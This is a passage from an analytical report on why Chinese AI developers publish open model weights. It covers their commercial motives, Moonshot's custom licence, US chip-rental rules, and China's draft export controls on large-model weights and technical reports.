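His most concrete reason was that many American customers will not send data to a Chinese company's servers, so they won't use Z.ai's API however good the model is. But they will run GLM on their own chips or through an American host such as Fireworks. The American market matters to Z.ai because it supplied half of the company's overseas revenue, even though India had more users. Some American companies have saved a lot of money this way. Inc. Russia cites Coinbase's chief executive as saying that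 the cryptocurrency exchange halved its AI spending after moving to Kimi and GLM.

Z.ai has also used openness to repair trust. In September 2026 it apologised for how its coding tool, ZCode, had handled data and then put the tool's code on GitHub, according to TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026). Programmers can read the code to see what the tool sends to Z.ai, which they couldn't learn from a model's weights.

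Fame in America also helps Chinese developers sell at home. Li said that Chinese technology media follow what prominent Americans post about Chinese models, and that Chinese businesses consider a developer's global reputation when choosing a supplier. Moonshot had learned the value of attention from its first Kimi model. *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Kevin Xu, an investor, and Graham Webster, recounts that the model was closed and won so few users that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones.

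Recruitment is also a plausible motive, but there is less evidence for it. Li said ByteDance and Alibaba can pay more than Z.ai, so Z.ai needs people who are ambitious and enjoy the work. Many of the people working on GLM are doctoral students, who see it as their biggest achievement. A published model and report give them something to show other researchers, which an internal model would not. But Li did not say anyone had joined Z.ai because it publishes weights.

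Publishing weights also helps make up for a shortage of chips. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, users complained within days that it was slow, and the company agreed. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* pointed out that published weights let other companies, including foreign hosts that are free to buy Nvidia's chips, serve the customers a developer can't. A developer with more customers than it can serve loses little when some go to another host. Moonshot struggled to meet demand again a year later and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after launching K3. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 that August, customers who remembered the K3 rush tried to reserve Z.ai's computing capacity in advance, according to KrASIA.

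Chinese chipmakers benefit too. According to TechNode, Huawei announced software for running K3.1 Pro on its Ascend systems around the time the weights came out. Because the weights are public, anyone who owns Huawei's machines can run the model on them. This makes the machines more useful and could eventually give developers an alternative to Nvidia. It is a weaker reason to publish, though, because Moonshot could have given Huawei the files privately. Alibaba designs its own AI chips and can adapt a closed model to them without involving another company.

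### What publishing costs

Once a model's weights are public under a permissive licence, another company can sell access to it without having paid to develop it. Li said customers often asked why they should pay Z.ai when they could run GLM themselves. To give them a reason, Z.ai offered faster responses, added services such as web search, and sold programmers a subscription so they did not have to count tokens. DeepSeek leaves more of the revenue from its models to others. Li said other companies install them for the many Chinese businesses that refuse to send data outside the company.

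Charging for text models is hard in China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese consumers and businesses pay for video generation but that income from other uses of AI remains weak. That seems to be why ByteDance and Kuaishou keep their best video models closed. According to the New York Times, as cited in Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*, Chinese prices are so low that companies lose more money as they gain users. Wei Shen, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the paper that an open model was a powerful way to distribute a product but "not a complete business model".

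Investors could force companies to stop publishing weights, though by late 2026 they had not done so. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August, and the company was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Moonshot passed $1 billion while publishing the weights of its flagship models, so a company can publish weights and still earn substantial revenue, though it may not make a profit.

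Z.ai's shareholders were patient as well. In July its founder, Tang Jie, told staff that the company would make its most advanced models as widely accessible as possible and would not try to make quick money from AI applications for two years. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* reported the memo and added that Z.ai's shares had surged after it announced a $4 billion share sale. Tang had reason to sound idealistic in a memo that soon reached the press, but the memo evidently did not lead investors to sell.

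### ChinaTalk's prediction and the replies

In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that the open period was ending. Alibaba had just launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its own cloud, and Z.ai was offering GLM-5-Turbo without releasing its weights. ChinaTalk attributed the change to a shortage of money. Investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into Z.ai and its rival MiniMax, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government praised open source in its documents but had paid for little of it, and ChinaTalk doubted that it would pay for more. ChinaTalk therefore expected companies to sell their best models and give away smaller or weaker ones for publicity. It expected this to hold even if DeepSeek V4 came out as a strong open model, because that would not change other companies'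 finances.

Catherine Thorbecke, writing in the Taipei Times the same month, accepted that the pressure was real but thought the companies had too much to lose by abandoning open releases entirely, because foreign developers who build on Chinese models also help to improve and spread them. She expected a mixture of open and closed releases and named DeepSeek's next model as the test. In July The Strategist also predicted a mixture, observing that only Alibaba had stepped back among the companies that had opened their flagships. It noted that the chair's statement at that month's Shanghai conference included a request for governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property, which would allow a struggling company to close its models without defying official policy. Tang himself had written in 2025 that the industry needed open and closed models as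 "two legs".

The replies have so far proved more accurate than ChinaTalk's forecast. DeepSeek published V4's weights by the end of April, and the weights of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed by the end of July. GLM-5-Turbo was weak evidence of a retreat, because Z.ai was keeping some side products closed while publishing the models it was best known for. It also kept GLM-5V-Turbo, a model that can read images, closed, but it released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License three days after paying subscribers got it (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

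ChinaTalk was right about Alibaba, but Alibaba's case doesn't fit its argument well. If lack of money drove companies to close their models, the start-ups should have closed first. Instead, Alibaba, the richest of the four companies, was the only one to close its flagship, and it had a large cloud business through which to sell the model. A company's ability to serve customers itself seems to matter more than how badly it needs the income.

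### Alibaba's flagships

Alibaba has changed course several times since September 2025. The table lists the main releases. A dash means that press accounts of the launch don't give the model's size.

| Model | Launch | Weights | Total / active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | over 1T / — |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | Published | 397B / 17B |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.5-Omni | April 2026 | Closed | — |
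| Qwen3.7 | By July 2026 | Closed | — |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Published ten days later | 2.4T / 95B |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed, with smaller versions promised | 2.4T / 71B |

According to Li, Alibaba kept some models, including Qwen3-Max, closed in order to sell them. On 19 July 2026, Alibaba unexpectedly said it would open Qwen3.8. It launched Qwen3.8-Max as a paid service on 3 August and promised to publish the weights the following week, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang Yiyi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba published the weights on 13 August. Lv (2026) reported in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that they were the first Alibaba had published for a model in its top Max tier.

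The Strategist thought Alibaba was probably responding to Xi Jinping's endorsement of openness at the Shanghai conference. Competition would explain the decision equally well. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights on 16 July, three days before Alibaba's announcement, so a closed Qwen3.8-Max would have had to compete with a free model of similar size. Xi's endorsement and Moonshot's launch were too close together for the timing to show which mattered more.

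Alibaba then launched Qwen4-Max without open weights on 16 November. Government pressure is one possible explanation, since Beijing had proposed its export controls a month earlier. Another is that Alibaba wanted to charge more, though it had not yet done so. Qwen4-Max cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Foreign customers had paid $2 and $6 for Qwen3.8-Max when it launched. The price and the number of active parameters both fell by a quarter, so Alibaba may have been passing on a lower running cost. It would also have had trouble raising the price while K3.1 Pro was free to download.

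Each time Alibaba closed a model, outsiders lost the weights, but it is less clear whether they also lost a technical report. Alibaba published one for Qwen3. It announced Qwen4-Max in a blog post, and Stan's account of the launch doesn't mention a report, but neither do the articles by Zhang Yiyi and Lv about the open Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba may therefore be disclosing less about its methods whether or not it publishes the weights.

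Without the weights, outsiders also have to take Alibaba's word for the size of Qwen4-Max. Alibaba has promised to release smaller versions, according to The Straits Times. These will be useful to programmers and researchers and will reveal something about the design of the Qwen4 family, but much less about how capable Qwen4-Max is.

Alibaba has less need than a start-up for other companies to run its models, because it plans to build 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032 and Qwen is already famous. Small open models can keep developers familiar with Qwen while the flagship brings paying customers to Alibaba's cloud.

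### Moonshot's licence

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than two weeks before Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max. The K3.1 Pro licence falls between open and closed. Its main commercial condition, which dates from K3's licence in July, requires hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

That condition applies to companies selling "model as a service". The K3 licence defines this as giving outsiders access to a model with control over its inputs, settings or training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Xu and Webster call the revenue limit "comically low", because it counts all of a company's revenue and nearly every cloud provider exceeds it. They expected Moonshot to take a share of what the hosts earn from Kimi but did not know how large a share.

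Most other users pay nothing. A bank can run the model internally, and a software company can build it into a particular feature of a product. A service that only passes requests on to another host is also exempt.

The other condition requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3.1-Pro", according to Metro Libre. Moonshot gets no money from this but has good reason to want the publicity. Thorbecke recounts that Cursor, an American coding start-up, confirmed only after long speculation that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5.

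Moonshot still gets the attention that comes from publishing weights, and it collects fees from the companies most likely to take its customers. Those fees should also make it harder for hosts to undercut Moonshot's own API, where K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3 did.

The arrangement requires hosts to contract with Moonshot, which the US government could prohibit much more easily than the use of freely licensed weights. Xu and Webster explain that a host could previously download a Kimi model and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether American courts would let the government ban such use, because downloading weights might count as receiving information. If Washington banned the contracts, Moonshot would lose its American licence fees and have to choose between returning to a free licence and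 giving up on American hosts.

The licence matters to outside observers mainly if they rent Kimi from a host instead of downloading it, because they then depend on the host having an agreement with Moonshot.

### The American chip rule and delayed releases

A new American rule could make these releases less frequent. Chinese companies cannot freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the operators of those data centres have needed an American licence to provide a Chinese company with more computing power than that of about 750 Nvidia H100s. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, 750 chips would take almost five months to pre-train V3 and more than fourteen months to pre-train V4-Pro. A company could still do useful research within the limit, but it could hardly train a flagship model fast enough to compete.

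Reuters reported the first effects on 26 November, in an article The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but was behind schedule. One of the article's anonymous sources said the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents its training chips mostly abroad, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. A source familiar with its operations thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. The company was looking for chips in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

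The rule had been in force for only a week, so it can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. Another reason, a source told Reuters, was that American companies had become better at stopping Chinese developers from training on their models' answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that these defences mainly slow the updates between flagships, which depend on post-training, while the chip rule would hurt the large pre-training runs that flagships need.

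Moonshot's estimate is for the worst case. Operators that were already renting chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

Z.ai's dependence on foreign chips for training is also uncertain. Li said in the ChinaTalk interview, when GLM-4.6 was the company's newest model, that Z.ai did all its training in China and served its overseas customers from Singapore. If that is still true, the rule would hinder Z.ai's service to foreign customers more than its training of GLM-5.5. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA, said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, and that Z.ai and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei on alternatives.

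A chip shortage could make a company more or less likely to publish its weights. A company that can't rent enough chips to serve its foreign customers has more reason to publish them and let American hosts serve the model, preferably for a fee. But if it can train only one flagship model a year, it has more to lose by letting competitors sell it.

### What the next releases would show

Moonshot and Z.ai have the strongest commercial reasons to keep publishing. Both want to win foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers, and neither has enough chips to serve everyone who wants its models. DeepSeek is also short of chips but charges nobody for its weights, so its openness probably depends more on what its founder and new investors want. Alibaba has good reasons to publish small models and few to publish its flagship. ByteDance has fewer still because, according to Li, it already dominates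 the sale of AI services through APIs in China.

Kimi K4 will be an especially good test of ChinaTalk's view if Moonshot goes ahead with its stock-market listing in early 2027. Publishing K4's weights soon after launch would show that a listed company can still give away its most expensive product, at least under a licence like K3's. Keeping K4 closed would be strong evidence for ChinaTalk's view, because Moonshot has benefited from openness as much as any Chinese company. GLM-5.5 will be a similar test for Z.ai, which is already listed.

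The small Qwen4 models won't settle the disagreement between ChinaTalk and its critics, since both expected Alibaba to keep releasing models like these. Publishing the weights of Qwen4-Max would be much more informative, even if Alibaba waited until a successor was on sale.

The chip rule may delay launches, so a long silence from a developer does not show that it has closed its models. The time between a model going on sale and its weights being published is a better measure. Li said that Z.ai published weights within a few hours of finishing a model. In 2026 that gap was three days for GLM-5.2 and at most twelve for Qwen3.8-Max, K3 and K3.1 Pro. If the gap grew to six months, outsiders would still get the weights, but the developer might already have replaced the model they were testing.

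## Chinese export controls and state secrecy

The Chinese government could lengthen that gap, or stop the releases altogether, whatever the companies want. In October 2026 it proposed requiring companies to get a licence to export the weights of their largest models, but it promised to issue licences almost automatically to companies that wanted to make their models open. If the draft becomes law, it will give officials power over open releases.

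### The path to the October draft

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology have repeatedly revised China's export catalogue since 2001. It lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the ministries added interfaces for interacting with AI and systems that recommend content to individual users to the licensed group, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. The first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times. The new entries meant that ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to transfer TikTok's recommendation algorithm to a foreign buyer. Both entries were still in the catalogue that took effect in July 2025.

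The government has also tried to limit what AI researchers tell foreigners in person. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about China's progress. Restricting travel is consistent with welcoming open weights, because researchers can describe abandoned designs and unreleased models that are not in any published files.

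Officials then turned to companies that moved abroad. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent developer that had moved to Singapore. In April 2026, China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion deal.

At a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control for open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026) describe the proposal in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file a notice with regulators. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Companies would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national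 security, or would do so only within a strictly controlled scope.

Chen was an academic giving his own view, though the setting made the proposal look more official. Another scholar at the roundtable, Gu Lingyun, worried that nobody can trace or recall weights once they are released, but also called them "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". A Chinese ministry or bank that has the weights can run a model offline on its own data, and no foreign supplier can cut it off.

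By early July the Commerce Ministry was discussing limits on overseas access to their models with the companies. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, cites three people familiar with the talks. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, and the talks covered both closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials raised the idea of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and discussed restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, against China.

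In his speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping endorsed openness as the first of four principles. In the second, he told countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster concluded that the government was embracing open models but had not decided how to balance them against security. The October draft supports his conclusion, because the Commerce Ministry said its AI controls were meant both to keep the technology controllable and to encourage open source.

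### What Announcement 48 proposes

On 16 October 2026, the two ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue and asked for comments by 15 November. The licences and prohibitions were only proposals at this stage. However, companies had to register any export of the 40 technologies from the day of the announcement, and must keep doing so until the revised catalogue takes effect, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

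Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that the ministries would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. The prohibited technologies include AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection.

The draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of large models, including the weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture design and methods for improving training or speeding up inference. The requirement would apply to a model that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

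The last condition is much vaguer than the others. In ChinaTalk's (2026) translation, the draft's note on it refers to rankings by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms. The rankings can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, among other things. A mediocre model could qualify because many people use it, and a good safety ranking could make a model harder to export.

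The draft has separate rules for training data. It would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and require licences for those trained on "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Important data would not count if anyone could lawfully obtain it from public sources. A model would also be exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and did not materially improve its ability to help develop core technology in the field concerned. For this exemption, the developer must also have taken the necessary security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers.

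If the ministries measure the 0.1 per cent in tokens, a training set as large as DeepSeek V4-Pro's could include 33 billion tokens of important data. Outsiders could not check the proportion, because DeepSeek and its rivals do not publish lists of their sources. Publishing one might give the authorities grounds to demand a licence, so this rule could make the companies even more secretive about data.

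Press accounts differ on how the conditions combine. According to a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, a model would need a licence if it ranked in the top ten, or if it had at least 2 trillion parameters and its developer had trained it on important data. Under these rules, Moonshot could export a model with 2.8 trillion parameters without a licence if the model ranked outside the top ten and was trained without important data.

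ChinaTalk, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026) all treat compute, size and rank as alternatives, any one of which is enough to require a licence. The lawyers' reading is more convincing. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the exceptions for important data exempt a model only from the data rule. That warning would have little point if a large model needed a licence only when its developer had used important data.

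### The exceptions for open releases

AI technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, falls outside the proposed controls. This exemption covers models that have already been released, but not a company's next model, because its weights aren't public yet. For that first release, the Commerce Ministry promised an automatic licence, to be issued almost as soon as the company applied. The ministry offered similar treatment to companies that build their own data centres abroad or do joint research with foreign resources, according to its explanation, which ITHome reprinted. According to Akin, automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, so a company could not use one to publish a prohibited technology.

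An ordinary licence would be much slower. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), the existing procedure requires an exporter to get approval, which can take 30 business days, before it starts serious negotiations with a foreign customer. After signing a contract, it can wait another 15 business days for the licence itself. The two waits can total nine weeks, whereas Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after the model went on sale. The procedure is also poorly suited to open releases, because a company that puts weights on Hugging Face has no particular customer and negotiates no contract.

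The ministry's explanation distinguishes between ways of offering the same restricted model abroad.

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Licence required |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence required, possibly automatic |
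| First open release of the weights | Licence required, with automatic approval promised |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

The controls would be stricter for a company that gives its weights to one foreign customer than for one that publishes them for everyone, including that customer. This makes sense if the ministry wants the influence and goodwill that come from open models and objects mainly to private transfers, though it seems odd if the aim is to keep the technology in China. The difference also gives a company some reason to publish its weights if it wants to avoid a slow licence.

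The draft is milder than the July talks had suggested. Reuters had described possible limits on foreign access to closed models, but the ministry did not restrict API access. The ministry says in its explanation that it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, and they may have persuaded it that foreign API customers were worth keeping.

The ministry could also tighten the rules quickly. According to Mondaq, the Foreign Trade Law lets the ministry temporarily restrict a technology that is not in the catalogue, with the State Council's approval. The promise of automatic licences would not prevent that. The ministry could loosen the rules too, and has said it will remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced.

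### Why parameter count matters first

The largest Chinese models have passed the parameter threshold but are well below the compute threshold. The table compares three models with both thresholds, using the 6 × N × D rule to estimate compute. The token counts for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are not known, so the estimates assume 15.5 to 33 trillion tokens for K3.1 Pro and 36 trillion for Qwen3.8-Max, the same number as for Qwen3.

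| Model | Total / active parameters | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | At least 2T parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6T / 49B | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 340 trillion | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T / 104B | 1–2 × 10²⁵ | 160 trillion | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4T / 95B | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 175 trillion | Yes |

For K3.1 Pro, the number of tokens needed is

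10²⁶ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion.

That is about five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Reinforcement learning would have to use several times as much compute as pre-training to make up the difference. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as of 20 October and found no released Chinese model above the threshold.

The mismatch arises because the size threshold counts total parameters, while the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameters. K3.1 Pro uses about 3.7 per cent of its parameters for each token. A 2-trillion-parameter model with the same proportion would have 74 billion active parameters, and training it on 33 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 per cent of the compute threshold. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with between 5 and 10 trillion parameters,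 according to The Straits Times. On the same assumptions, the largest would take about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is still below the compute threshold.

American rules, beginning with President Biden's 2023 executive order, have used the same compute figure for developers whose models take far more computation to train than China's. Without the parameter threshold, the Chinese ministries' controls would cover the country's existing models only if they ranked in the top ten.

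V4-Pro is below both numbers, but might still have ranked in a top ten for usage or training efficiency. In practice, the final controls should not affect any of the three models, because their weights are already public. The rules would mainly affect their successors, such as Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters.

The size threshold is also easier for outsiders to check, whereas a rule based on compute alone would have given companies a reason to understate or omit their token counts. ChinaTalk points out that a company could still avoid the threshold by designing a model with just under 2 trillion parameters. Several new models with 1.9 trillion parameters would be a sign that developers expected licences to cause them trouble.

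### What would happen to technical reports

The draft could affect technical reports even if companies continue to publish weights. A report on a covered model would probably describe its architecture and methods for optimising training, which both count as core technology. The public-domain exception covers methods that have already appeared in a paper. But the ministry's list of activities eligible for automatic licences includes open-sourcing but not the first publication of a paper. It is therefore unclear how a company should treat a new report.

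One interpretation is that a report published with open weights is part of the open-source release and gets the same automatic licence. Another is that a paper needs no licence because it does not give a foreign organisation permission to use anything. A cautious company lawyer might accept neither and advise the engineers to shorten the report.

Cutting the description of the architecture from a technical report would hide little, because the model's files must specify the architecture for anyone to run it. Cutting the training methods would hide much more, since outsiders could not have worked out from V4's weights that DeepSeek used Muon for most of the model, or how it handled sudden jumps in error. Secrecy about training would therefore hinder the study of Chinese methods more than it would hinder tests of Chinese capability.

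Developers might avoid the problem by publishing a method before using it on a large model. DeepSeek did this with GRPO, which it published with a small model before using it to train R1. Under the draft, a method published early would normally be in the public domain by the time the company trained a model large enough for the controls to apply. Researchers would still learn about the method, but perhaps not whether or how the company had used it in its flagship model.

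Weights can also reveal what a company left out of its report, which gives the company and the state another reason to withhold the weights. On 12 November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

Developers begin training by filling a model with random-looking numbers, which depend partly on how many processing units the chip has. Some of these numbers survive training almost unchanged. DePue generated the starting numbers for many chip designs and compared them with the numbers in the models. A Blackwell B300 chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows he tested in V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, while an older H100 could not. For V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, the surviving numbers matched larger Blackwell systems.

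The method can identify the chip that produced the starting numbers, but not where it was, who owned it or whether the rest of the training used the same kind of chip. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked his findings, but he did not name them. By 14 November no outside group had fully repeated his tests on physical chips, and his public data did not include V4-Pro or K3.1 Pro. If he is right, DeepSeek disclosed in its weights a detail it had left out of V4's technical report. The detail is embarrassing because American rules require a licence to sell Blackwell chips to China, although a company could have rented the chips abroad.

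### Registrations and releases since October

The registration duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk connects the foreign-control rule to Manus, since a company in Manus's position would now have to register before changing hands. Exporters must judge for themselves whether a technology is covered. On the form, they give details of the foreign recipient, the destination, the intended use, the expected value and the technology's secrecy grade.

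None of the listed cases explicitly mentions open-source releases. But an open licence allows people abroad to use the weights, so an open release could count as licensing. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, suggested that officials did see open releases as covered. It said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan (2026) reported the claim in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* but could not verify it, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The account had an interest in reassuring the industry and told companies they could carry on selling as usual.

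If the post is accurate, the two companies completed the process within six days. But a company does not normally obtain "rights" by registering. Jincheng Tongda & Neal distinguish registration, in which a company tells the government about its exports, from a licence, which permits them. The post implies that officials were already giving permission while the licensing rules were still a draft.

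It is also unclear what DeepSeek registered. None of its released models had reached 2 trillion parameters. It may have been preparing a larger one, or it may have thought an existing model ranked in a global top ten. It may also have registered a different listed technology, such as an agent, or registered as a precaution.

Moonshot provided a clearer test when it published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the consultation was still open. The model was plainly large enough to need registration if open releases count as exports. Beijing evidently did not prevent the release, but the Yuyuan Tantian post did not mention Moonshot, and whether the company registered is not publicly known.

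ChinaTalk had argued that the draft gave companies an incentive to publish large models before the rules became final, because weights already published would be exempt. Moonshot's timing shows little sign of a rush. It waited about as long after launch to release K3.1 Pro's weights as it had with K3, although it may have launched the model earlier than planned.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted an article on 3 December that still called the announcement a consultation draft, so the registration duty was apparently still in force. But the article describes the consultation period in the present tense, so the firm may have written it some weeks earlier. The ministries had given no date for the final version.

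### How the forecasts compare

In August Webster suggested that Beijing had not already stopped open releases because officials felt they had time, since American developers were ahead and would probably encounter new dangers first. He thought it unlikely that the Communist Party would ban open releases for fear of dissidents using uncensored models, as a common theory predicts, because China already identifies and watches people online, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thought cyberattacks or biological weapons were more likely to change officials' minds.

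He expected the government to restrict open releases only if it had no other way to reduce a risk that outweighed the economic and reputational benefits. The October draft broadly fits this expectation. It would prohibit exports of certain tools for attacking networks, while leaving most large models eligible for automatic licences if their developers publish them.

Risk explains the rest of the announcement less well. Solar panels have no obvious use as weapons, and a global ranking for training efficiency is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. These entries look more like an attempt to keep valuable technology under Chinese control. Webster's August article gave this motive little attention, but in July he had written in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that officials might decide open releases undermined national competitiveness.

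ChinaTalk puts more emphasis on competition. It describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that other countries depend on and Beijing can therefore use as leverage, as it has with rare earths. It also quotes Xi arguing in 2020 that protecting intellectual property is part of protecting national security. ChinaTalk's explanation fits the solar and chip-design entries better than Webster's does. But AI models give Beijing little leverage while anyone can download them, and the ministry has promised to let companies keep publishing. Beijing would have real leverage only if it refused to license a model that foreigners wanted and could not get elsewhere.

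Cheung and Wang predicted that China would adopt something like Chen's three tiers. The draft has that structure but is more permissive than the scheme they described. Most models would need no licence, the largest and highest-ranked would need one, and companies could not export some technologies at all. Chen's middle tier included a security assessment, whereas the ministry has promised companies automatic licences for open releases. His top tier covered core technology that affected national security. The draft prohibits certain uses and models trained on core data, but sets no level of general capability above which a company must keep its weights private.

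A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing the weights changed little, because few people had enough chips to run such large models in a way that would threaten China. Only the United States did, the engineer said, and it already had better models. Officials who share this view have little reason to refuse a licence now, but the argument would weaken if chips became cheaper or a Chinese model took the lead.

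### Signs of licensing and signs of secrecy

In July Webster suggested watching for two signs that the government was limiting open models: a company keeping its best model closed after publishing earlier ones, and an open model with limits required by the government. By the end of November two cases resembled these signs, but neither shows that the government intervened. Alibaba had kept Qwen4-Max closed after opening Qwen3.8-Max, but it had a cloud business to protect. Moonshot had cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training and described the filtering as its own policy.

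The first model with more than 2 trillion parameters sold after the catalogue is final will be more informative, especially if it comes from Moonshot or Z.ai, which have strong commercial reasons to publish. If the weights follow within two weeks, as they did for K3 and K3.1 Pro, the automatic licence probably works as promised. If several companies start taking nine weeks or more to publish the weights of their largest models but still publish smaller ones quickly, officials are probably reviewing each large release. A delay at only one company could have many other causes, such as a chip shortage.

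Technical reports can show a different kind of secrecy. DeepSeek had already stopped naming its training hardware by April 2026, six months before the draft, so another report that omits it would not be evidence of state pressure. State pressure would be a more plausible explanation if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all stopped describing their training methods soon after the rules became final, particularly if they still described them for models below the threshold. If the reports became vaguer for models of every size, a change in company policy would be more likely.

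The wording of the final catalogue will also indicate what the ministries intend. Adding academic papers to the activities that get automatic licences would suggest that the ministries want the reports to continue. Removing open-sourcing from that list would be the clearest move toward restriction, because companies would then need ordinary approval for each large open model.

A refusal may be harder to observe, because a company has little to gain from announcing that its government has overruled it. The best evidence might be a company that promised to publish a model's weights and never did, but kept selling access to the model abroad. The draft would allow those sales because its controls don't cover API access.
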